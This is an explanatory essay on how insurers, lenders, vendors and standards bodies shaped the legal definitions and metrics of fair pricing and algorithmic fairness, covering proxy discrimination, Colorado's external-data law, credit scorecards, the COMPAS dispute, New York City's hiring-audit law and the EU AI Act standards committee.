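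The board confirmed its decision to withdraw the ratemaking statement on April 1, 2021. It said the statement was old and overlapped with the newer standards of practice, which bind actuaries in the United States. Regulators replied that citing five pages was far easier than working through many separate standards. The board agreed and asked the American Academy of Actuaries to write a practice note bringing the guidance together, but the Academy answered that its practice notes were not meant to codify accepted practice. On May 7 the board reinstated the statement for use in the United States. Regulators had scheduled a meeting for May 11 solely to discuss the withdrawal, and a CAS staff actuary confirmed that the board wanted to settle the matter before then.

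Jessica Leong, the society's president, said that price optimization "was never part of the discussion" and that the board had only wanted to tidy up duplicate guidance. Nothing in the published account contradicts her, and the board was also willing to drop two other documents at the same time, which supports her explanation. The effect on consumers would have been the same whatever the board's motive. Hunter said advocates had used the four principles very effectively for decades in fights over insurers' rates.

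A definition written by an industry can therefore bind that industry, at least while outsiders can invoke it. Insurers that had defended charging women and men different prices on the grounds that the prices matched cost could hardly say cost was irrelevant when they wanted to charge loyal customers more. Birny Birnbaum, an economist and former Texas regulator who directs the Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), later accused the trade groups of trying to do this by citing risk-based pricing to oppose limits on credit scores while supporting price optimization.

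The episode also exposed a weakness in relying on a private document. A professional society's board had removed a text that regulators used to apply public law, and the regulators had no vote in the decision. They got the text back because they acted together and could threaten to write their own version. A consumer group alone would have had much less leverage. One participant at the May 11 meeting proposed that the NAIC adopt its own principles, which would not depend on "the unilateral decisions of a private organization". The regulators set the idea aside, so the CAS still controlled the text.

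### Five definitions of proxy discrimination

By then a dispute over another term had begun. In August 2020 the NAIC adopted principles on artificial intelligence under which insurers should avoid "proxy discrimination", but did not define the term. The principles had no legal force, but states could easily adopt the phrase in their laws, and whoever defined it first would have an advantage.

In December 2021, the NAIC's committee on race and insurance heard a CAS presentation comparing five approaches. The comparison appears in NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Workstream Three* (2021). Kudakwashe Chibanda, the actuary who made the comparison, explained it further in a research paper.

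| Organization | What counts as proxy discrimination | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | A variable that acts wholly or partly as a statistical stand-in for race, ethnicity or income | Unclear |
| NAIC | Not defined, but insurers should also avoid harmful unintended consequences | No |
| National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) | Intentionally substituting a neutral factor for a protected one in order to discriminate | Yes |
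| Center for Economic Justice | Using a factor whose correlation with a protected class causes "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes" | No |
| American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) | Using a neutral classification to evade a ban, as a form of disparate treatment | Yes |

In a 2007 study, the Federal Trade Commission tested whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022) reports that the agency first found that the scores predicted claims among people of the same race. It then compared average risk between groups, because a score cannot stand in for race if race is unrelated to risk, and found some proxy effect. The scores still predicted claims after the agency added race, ethnicity and income to the model, though less strongly. They would therefore have violated a law against any proxy effect, but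 not one against only pure proxies.

The special committee on race at NCOIL, an association of state lawmakers that writes model insurance laws, had already voted 7–3 on March 5, 2021, for a definition that begins "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a factor based on race". According to the minutes, NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2021), Senator Neil Breslin of New York, who chaired the committee and sponsored the definition, argued that "proxy" implies a deliberate act of authorization and read out dictionary entries in support. But one of those entries included something you use to represent something else "that you are trying to measure or calculate", which is the statistical meaning and requires no intent.

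Breslin's stronger argument was about who should decide. He said disparate impact had generally been legal in insurance, and legislatures had dealt with socially unfair factors one at a time, after hearing all sides. Requiring intent would keep proxy discrimination separate from disparate impact and let legislatures continue to decide factor by factor. He also warned that undefined terms cause trouble for regulators and courts, citing a Colorado bill introduced that week that used "proxy discrimination" without defining it.

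Both main trade groups backed the definition. Frank O'Brien of APCIA called it consistent with most case law. Erin Collins of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) said that no rating factor could pass a test based on outcomes, since customers' demographics never line up perfectly with any factor. She added that insurers would have to collect and store sensitive customer data and face lawsuits over every factor they used. Her argument about rating factors leaves out the defense of legitimate business need, but her concern about data is harder to dismiss.

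Three legislators voted no. Edmond Jordan of Louisiana called the definition a step backwards and doubted that it would reduce discrimination at all. He asked whether the people most affected were being heard if the committee went ahead over their complaints. Kevin Cahill of New York said that proxy discrimination can occur without intent, especially with artificial intelligence, and cited a law review article on the subject. Pam Hunter, also of New York, said that very poor people of color were concentrated in parts of her area, where a zip code could largely serve as a proxy for race.

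In April NCOIL included the definition in a model law, which binds nobody until a state enacts it. Birnbaum says the trade groups urged NCOIL to do this. The minutes show that the trade groups supported the definition, but Shapo attributes the draft to NCOIL's own staff. The evidence of industry authorship is therefore weaker than it is for the 1980 Statement, where named actuaries wrote the text.

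The American Academy of Actuaries took a middle position at the December meeting. It wanted to keep the existing cost-based definition of unfair discrimination, but warned that intent could be hard to prove. Its example was an insurer that charges more for blue cars because they cost more to insure, when members of a protected class buy most of them. The Academy advised regulators to measure the effect on protected groups instead of intent.

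### One pricing model under an intent test and an outcome test

Suppose a home insurer sets prices by the age of the house. It covers 1,000 homes owned by people in group A and 1,000 owned by people in group B, and does not record anyone's group. Group B's homes cost more to insure because they are farther from fire stations. Within each group, old and new homes cost the same to insure.

| Homes | Number | Expected cost | Price by age of home |
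|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, newer | 800 | $800 | $880 |
| Group A, older | 200 | $800 | $1,120 |
| Group B, newer | 200 | $1,200 | $880 |
| Group B, older | 800 | $1,200 | $1,120 |

Older homes cost the insurer $1,120 on average and newer ones $880, so it charges those amounts. NCOIL's definition depends on why the insurer chose home age as a factor. Its analysts wanted to predict claims and had no data on group membership, so the model passes. It also passes the traditional cost test because each class pays its average cost, even though Group B pays $144 more on average.

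Birnbaum proposed a different test to the NAIC, using the regression methods that insurers already apply. The insurer fits its model twice, the second time with race as a control variable:

claims = b₀ + b₁ × age of home + b₂ × race + error

If b₁ falls to about zero once race is in the model, the age of the home was predicting race rather than claims, and the insurer should drop it. If b₁ barely changes but race still matters, Birnbaum calls the result disparate impact. The questions are then whether the insurer needs the factor and whether a less discriminatory one would work. If b₁ shrinks but doesn't reach zero, as happened with credit scores in the 2007 study, the insurer could keep the factor with its smaller, corrected weight. Race is used only in the test, not to set prices.

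In the example, b₁ falls from $240 to zero, so the model fails. Whether removing such a factor makes prices more accurate, as Birnbaum argues, depends on what replaces it. If the insurer charges everyone $1,000, group B's extra $144 disappears and prices match costs less well than before. If the insurer prices by distance from a fire station, prices match costs perfectly, but group B pays $400 more. An outcome test can identify a bad proxy without establishing what a fair price would be.

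As an example, Birnbaum told NCOIL that after a legal challenge in the 1990s, insurers stopped relying on the age and value of homes and used their condition instead, which predicted claims better and made insurance easier to get in communities of color. Shapo replied that the insurers had settled a lawsuit, and that settling did not show they had concluded that their old factors were proxies for race.

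Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who co-wrote the article Cahill had cited, told the NAIC that an intent test would miss the substitutes that machine-learning models find for banned factors. Victims of domestic violence, for example, have a higher risk of property damage, so a home insurer's model might identify them from social media data and raise their premiums without anyone knowing.

### The federal housing rule

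Home insurers already faced an outcome test in federal law. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule confirming that people could bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and setting out what each side had to prove. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), NAMIC and another insurance trade group quickly challenged the rule in court, though the other group later dropped out. State regulators had raised a similar objection in 1996, when the NAIC told the US Supreme Court that disparate impact "overthrows" state laws allowing insurers to use neutral, rationally based guidelines.

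The Supreme Court weakened the challenge in 2015, when it held by five votes to four in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Still, Chibanda wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet won a disparate-impact suit against an insurance company. The rule probably affected insurers mainly through the threat of litigation, which can produce settlements like the ones Birnbaum described.

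Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports that HUD justified its January 2026 proposal to remove the rule by arguing that courts should decide when a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect. In NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), civil rights and consumer groups urged HUD not to finalize the change. In September, NFHA still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard. Removal would end the rule that insurers had sued over, but people could still bring disparate-impact claims because the 2015 decision interprets the Act itself.

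### Colorado's law on external data and algorithms

Colorado took the opposite approach to NCOIL. Four months after the committee's vote, the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which covers insurers' use of credit scores, shopping habits, social media and other external data, and of algorithms that use such data. Regardless of intent, the bill's definition of unfair discrimination includes using data or models that correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome, if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. The final text does not use the term "proxy discrimination".

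The last condition keeps part of the cost standard. In the home insurance example, group B pays $144 more but costs $400 more, so the insurer could argue that the outcome does not exceed what losses justify. The same model would fail under Birnbaum's regression. Schwarcz had warned the NAIC that tests comparing groups' losses with their premiums accept any price difference that matches risk, even one that arises from membership in the protected group.

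The legislature made other concessions. Insurers do not have to test traditional underwriting practices unless they feed them into a model that also uses external data. The documents insurers give the state are confidential, and nobody can subpoena them or use them as evidence in a private lawsuit. The commissioner can use them in enforcement and publish aggregated data, but a customer who suspects discrimination cannot see the insurer's test results. This confidentiality makes the definition harder for outsiders to contest, however broadly the legislature worded it.

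The act left the testing method to the insurance commissioner, who had to consult insurers, consumer representatives and others. The Division of Insurance began with a rule on governance. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) called the first draft "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable. The Division adopted the rule for life insurers in September 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. The current text, the Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, requires board oversight, an inventory of models, documented procedures and a signed statement of compliance. Insurers must look for unfair discrimination by race, although the act also protects religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics.

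Insurers must correct any unfair discrimination they detect through the Division's quantitative testing requirements. But the Division had not adopted any testing requirements by June 10, 2026, when it reissued a bulletin excusing insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). The final governance rule also dropped a proposed duty to evaluate external data for bias (Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025). Five years after the act passed, an insurer could therefore prove that it had a committee and a set of procedures without reporting whether Black customers paid more. Edelman's research suggests that judges and regulators may start to treat the procedures as evidence of fair outcomes.

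The Division proposed a test for life insurers in September 2023. Under the draft, described in Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), insurers would check whether they declined Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants at a different rate from white applicants, or charged these groups different premiums per $1,000 of cover. A statistical difference of 5 percent or more would trigger a second round of tests to find the variables responsible.

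Because life insurers generally do not know their customers' race, the draft required them to estimate it from names and addresses. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, combines three kinds of population data:

P(group | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(place | group)

Suppose that 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and that the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups. If the applicant's neighborhood is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and four in 10,000 white Americans, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black falls from 60 to 27 percent. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's names are unrelated to where they live.

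Debevoise, a law firm that advises insurers, objected that the method has a significant error rate. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) added that insurers could get different results by using a different census or by assigning each person to one group instead of keeping the probabilities for each group. Its letter also criticized the statistical tests because a very large insurer might find a statistically significant difference that is trivial, while a small one might have too few applicants from some groups to detect any difference.

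These are reasonable objections, but errors in estimating race can also make insurers look better. If a fifth of the people in each of two estimated groups belonged to the other, and the errors were otherwise random, a true gap of 8 percentage points in approval rates would appear as 4.8 points. If the trigger were 5 points, the insurer would avoid the second round. The errors are unlikely to be random, however. The method would often count Black applicants in mostly white suburbs as white, so the test would partly compare neighborhoods and could overstate the effect of race if an insurer's decisions depend on where people live. Asking applicants directly would avoid much of this, but the act does not require it, and Collins had objected at the NCOIL meeting to the prospect of her own insurer having to request and store such information.

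In its letter, the Academy also returned to the argument from the Florida case. It asked Colorado not to call the relationship between a factor and mortality "direct", because the word might imply that the factor causes death. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry group ACLI presented its own draft of the testing regulation in June 2024, and that the Division held a meeting that September to discuss it.

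## Fairness metrics in credit, sentencing and hiring

Colorado's draft test for life insurers compares approval rates and prices between racial groups. A regulator could instead check how accurately a model predicts for each group, or how often it makes each kind of mistake. A model that passes one of these tests can fail another. Lenders, courts and employers have all faced this choice of metric, and firms influenced it differently in each field. A credit-scoring company sold lenders a statistical method and argued that its accuracy made it fair. The vendor of a criminal risk score chose a favorable metric from several existing ones. In New York City, industry lobbied to limit which hiring tools the metric covered.

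### Scorecards and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Some retailers and lenders reportedly began scoring credit applicants on their own in the 1940s. Fair, Isaac and Company, the California firm behind the FICO score, installed the first commercially produced credit scorecards in 1958. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how they worked. A clerk asked the applicant questions, looked up the points for each answer on a printed card and added them up. Managers chose the score an applicant needed. To set the points, Fair, Isaac's analysts went through a lender's paper files and compared borrowers who had repaid with borrowers who had not. The retailer Montgomery Ward, an early customer, later told Congress that home ownership, for example, would help to separate good borrowers from bad ones if 90 percent of the good but only 20 percent of the bad owned homes, while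 sex would not help if 60 percent of both groups were men.

In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. These bans threatened to remove predictive factors from scorecards. In *What Lenders See*, Poon (2012) uses the congressional record to show how the industry resisted. Fair, Isaac did not testify on the Act, but its customers did, using its explanations. Richard Cremer of Montgomery Ward, which had 26 scorecards, contrasted them with "blackballing", in which a lender turned away everyone in a suspect group. A scorecard weighed about 12 characteristics together, so no single one could cause a rejection. Some in the industry asked Congress to forbid only decisions based "solely" on a protected characteristic, which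 would have exempted scorecards.

Montgomery Ward submitted a paper that defined a lending process as fair if the lender refused applicants only when an accurate calculation, based on relevant experience, showed that their risk was too high. This definition is close to actuarial fairness, with default in place of an insured loss. A federal commission had already compared credit to insurance in 1972, when it called statistical discrimination "as acceptable in extending consumer credit as it is in underwriting insurance".

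At a Senate hearing in 1978, a senator asked William Fair, one of the company's founders, whether the law should let lenders use race if it predicted repayment. Fair said yes, and gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He argued that if Congress wanted to favor a group, it should say so openly, for instance by requiring a 1 percent higher acceptance rate for women, and leave the scorecards unchanged. One advantage of this proposal was that anyone could measure whether lenders had met such a target, whereas a scorecard that omits sex may still include answers that act as proxies for it.

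But a scorecard can learn only from the loans a lender has already made. When an executive at Household Finance suggested that Black borrowers repaid less reliably than comparable white ones, the other founder, Earl Isaac, had his team build one scorecard with race and one without, and the two performed equally well. Poon points out that the files covered only people Household had chosen to lend to. Nobody could tell from them how the rejected applicants would have repaid. If Household's staff had been stricter with Black applicants, those who got loans would have been unusually safe borrowers.

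Congress gave scorecards no general exemption, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives special status to an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) covers systems that evaluate applicants mechanically. The developer must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period and design the system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests. The system must also be validated with accepted statistical methods and revalidated periodically. Regulation B classifies every other way of evaluating applicants as "judgmental".

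Under the version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a lender whose system qualifies may use age directly as a predictor, but age cannot count against anyone who is 62 or older. If a scorecard gives its highest age score, say 20 points, to people in their forties, it must give a 70-year-old at least 20. The Federal Reserve (2010) explained that scoring systems may not use any other protected characteristic, so race and sex are forbidden however well they predict repayment. Regulators therefore gave statistically sound systems more freedom to use age, but did not accept Fair's view that statistical soundness makes a factor fair.

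The Act still helped sell scorecards. Regulators applied the disparate-impact test from *Griggs* to credit, calling it the effects test. A lender might therefore have to prove that its criteria were related to creditworthiness. A scorecard supplied that evidence and showed that the lender had treated applicants consistently. In 1976 a banking magazine told lenders without a scoring system to start using one "fast, and well". David Hsia, a Federal Reserve lawyer, visited Fair, Isaac in 1977 and then published a detailed article on credit scoring and the Act.

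Poon concludes that Fair, Isaac lost the philosophical argument but that its technology came into use anyway. Ochigame, summarizing this research, puts more weight on the company's efforts to make scoring the accepted way to demonstrate compliance. Poon's evidence suggests that the company had less control than Ochigame's summary implies, since Congress rejected its main argument and Hsia still considered almost everything about scoring under the Act unsettled. Fair, Isaac turned scoring into a commercial product and taught regulators how it worked, but its definition of fairness did not become law.

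The law moved closer to Fair's position in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April rule removed the effects test (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Under the bureau's new official commentary, neutral criteria are illegal only if they act as proxies designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. This resembles the intent test that state legislators endorsed for insurance in 2021. Lenders still cannot score race itself. The rule also stops them from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, so it restricts the open favoring that Fair had recommended instead.

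Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Courts could still restore the effects test. Two organizations filed a lawsuit against the rule in October, the second so far, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

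### COMPAS and two measures of a fair score

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts used it in decisions about bail and, in some states, sentencing. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored 5 or more.

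The vendor, Northpointe, answered that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued for predictive parity, which requires that a high-risk label be equally reliable for each group. Among defendants with scores of 5 or more in ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. A judge could therefore draw about the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race.

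The two sides' figures are connected by an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published during the dispute:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here "flagged" means labeled as high-risk, and each term describes one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
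- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had flagged.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged.

The identity can be derived by counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A and only 30 percent of group B are arrested again.

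| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 129 | 77 |
| All people with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 11% |

In both groups, 70 percent of the flagged people have a new arrest, so the tool achieves predictive parity. But a person with no new arrest is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more true positives, so at the same 70 percent rate it also has more false positives, and they are spread over a smaller number of people with no new arrest.

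Lowering group A's false positive rate to 11 percent would also change the tool's PPV or the share of later rearrested people it flags in that group. If the tool still flagged 60 percent of the people who were later rearrested, its PPV in group A would have to rise to 84 percent, so a flag would imply a different likelihood of rearrest in each group. If the PPV stayed at 70 percent, the tool could flag only 26 percent of the people in group A who were later rearrested. Developers can avoid this conflict only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never wrongly flags anyone. Neither was true in Broward County, where 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were rearrested.

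Both sides' figures could therefore be right, and choosing between the measures means deciding which mistakes matter most. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to object to a high false positive rate, which raises the risk of being jailed needlessly. A judge may care more that a given score means the same thing for everyone, and a potential victim may care most about reoffenders the tool rates as low risk. We can use mathematics to work out the trade-offs, but not to decide whose interests should come first.

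Both measures also rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the apparent difference in reoffending comes from policing. A tool could then achieve predictive parity on arrests while overstating how often Black defendants commit new crimes. Equalizing false positive rates would not fix this, because the arrest data also determine who counts as a false positive.

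Northpointe used an existing measure, predictive parity. Researchers on educational testing had used similar standards since the 1960s, and predictive parity is a coarser form of calibration, which Fröhlich and Williamson link to actuarial fairness. A vendor that had tried to predict arrests accurately could expect to do well on predictive parity. ProPublica also chose a measure that supported its conclusion but, unlike Northpointe, was not selling the tool.

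In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on an appeal by Eric Loomis, who had objected that he could not examine the secret formula behind Northpointe's COMPAS scores. The court let judges consider the scores at sentencing as long as they did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about how the tool classified minority offenders. It did not adopt Northpointe's metric, predictive parity, or its critics' metric as a legal test. Secrecy protected Northpointe more than predictive parity did, because defendants could dispute a score but could not see how the company had weighted the factors behind it.

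### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 to regulate software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* lists an employer's main duties: commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

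The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool advances 120 of 400 men and 72 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The ratio is a test of statistical independence, as is a requirement that men and women face the same distribution of insurance premiums. An auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance for any group.

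For tools that score candidates without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

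Federal agencies were using this metric by 1978, when they adopted a "four-fifths rule" that generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the vendors did not invent it. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case. The required audit also excludes age and disability.

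Industry had more influence over which tools needed an audit. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's final rules of April 2023, software meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. The first draft, from September 2022, also covered employers that used the output to "modify" such conclusions, but the city dropped that word. But the final rules widened another part of the definition by removing a technical condition on what counted as machine learning.

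*Auditing Work*, a 2024 study by Lara Groves and colleagues based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, names industry lobbying to narrow the definition as one reason the law failed to establish effective auditing. The interviews are indirect evidence of why the city changed its rules, and auditors have a financial interest in a law that covers more tools. Other groups also took part, including the research institute Data & Society, which commented on the second draft in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The final definition still left employers much of the decision about which tools were covered.

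In *Null Compliance*, another 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither may have broken the law, used no such software or decided that the law did not cover their software, and an outsider could not tell which. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

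The city had trouble finding violations too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential violations. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

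New York City's Local Law 144 remains in force. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, which should make enforcement more active. More inspections could catch employers that ignore the law, but an employer that gives a software score no more weight than an interview still won't need an audit unless the city changes its definition of the tools the law covers.

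## Who writes the European standards for AI

New York City wrote the metric for hiring software into its own rules. The EU's AI Act also covers hiring software, as one of many "high-risk" uses, but leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. The Act requires a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. It doesn't specify how accurate a system must be or how much bias is too much.

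The European Commission, the EU's executive, described how standards fill these gaps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks recognized standards bodies to write standards for particular requirements. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025 to match the final Act.
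2. A joint committee of the two, called JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups.
3. The national standards bodies open each draft to public comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Providers that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

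Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that ignores it has to devise and defend its own method. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects most companies to follow the standards for that reason (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

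### Which systems need an outside check

Following a standard can also spare a provider an outside assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can assess themselves only if they fully apply the referenced standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an independent organization that a government has approved to assess products. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, can assess themselves whether or not they use the standards. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

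The wording of a standard can determine whether any outsider examines a facial recognition system before it goes on sale. National authorities can still investigate a system afterward, so the presumption of conformity is not final.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. When the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for a list, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people whom others had described as members and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

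| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one member, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The study counts corporations and consultancies together in its headline figure of 55 percent because consultants do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Its sources also suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

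The Commission told the study's researchers in January 2025 that industry was still the majority. But a year later it pointed the Ombudsman to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched the questionnaire in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

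The two counts may conflict less than they seem. If the 24 consultants were classed as independent, 62 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would come from outside corporations. The disagreement would then be about whom the consultants work for, which cannot be determined from either count.

The LinkedIn sample is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the 57 missing experts were. The study may overstate the business share, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise their membership online than a civil servant does, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who listed it.

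CEN and CENELEC sent the Ombudsman their own statement, which gave no membership figures. They said they had done more than usual to keep the public informed, citing a committee website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

Membership of a standards committee is weak evidence that someone helped write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards.

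### Fees, votes and funded places

A company joins by paying a membership fee to a national standards body and then asking for a place on its AI committee. That committee agrees on the country's position, which the national delegation takes to JTC 21. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points, which looked like consensus, but it turned out that "they all have the same line manager".

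National delegations vote on the drafts, so the makeup of the national committees matters. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed committee members came from industry. In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, two of 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its committee agreed on, but can influence that position beforehand and choose how to present it.

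Time is probably a bigger obstacle than fees. A member from a nonprofit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents, and experts typically pay for their own travel. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organizations to take part in standards work. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, receives €1.65 million. These grants cover standards for every kind of product, and AI is only a small part of that work.

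According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the four organizations work as full experts in the groups that write the drafts but only observe the main committee. They cannot vote, but they can comment during the public enquiry and the formal vote, and can submit opinions that every voter sees while the ballot is open.

The funded groups have a real role in the drafting. A representative of Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. But a funded group that loses an argument over the text has to persuade national delegations to vote against the text, and companies have far more people on the committees that instruct those delegations.

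### What a risk management standard has to decide

One of the drafts, known as prEN 18228, deals with risk management. The underlying requirement is Article 9 of the Act, which answers some questions with a process and leaves others to the provider:

| Question | Answer in Article 9 | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider look for risks? | Yes, throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Documented process |
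| How must it test the system? | Against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Documented process, with numbers the provider chooses |
| What error rate is too high? | None given | Left to the provider |
| How much risk may remain? | An amount "judged to be acceptable" | Left to the provider |

Article 9 gives no numerical answer to any of these questions. A standard could add numbers, but one that covers exam grading, hiring and border checks can hardly set the same acceptable error rate for all of them. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

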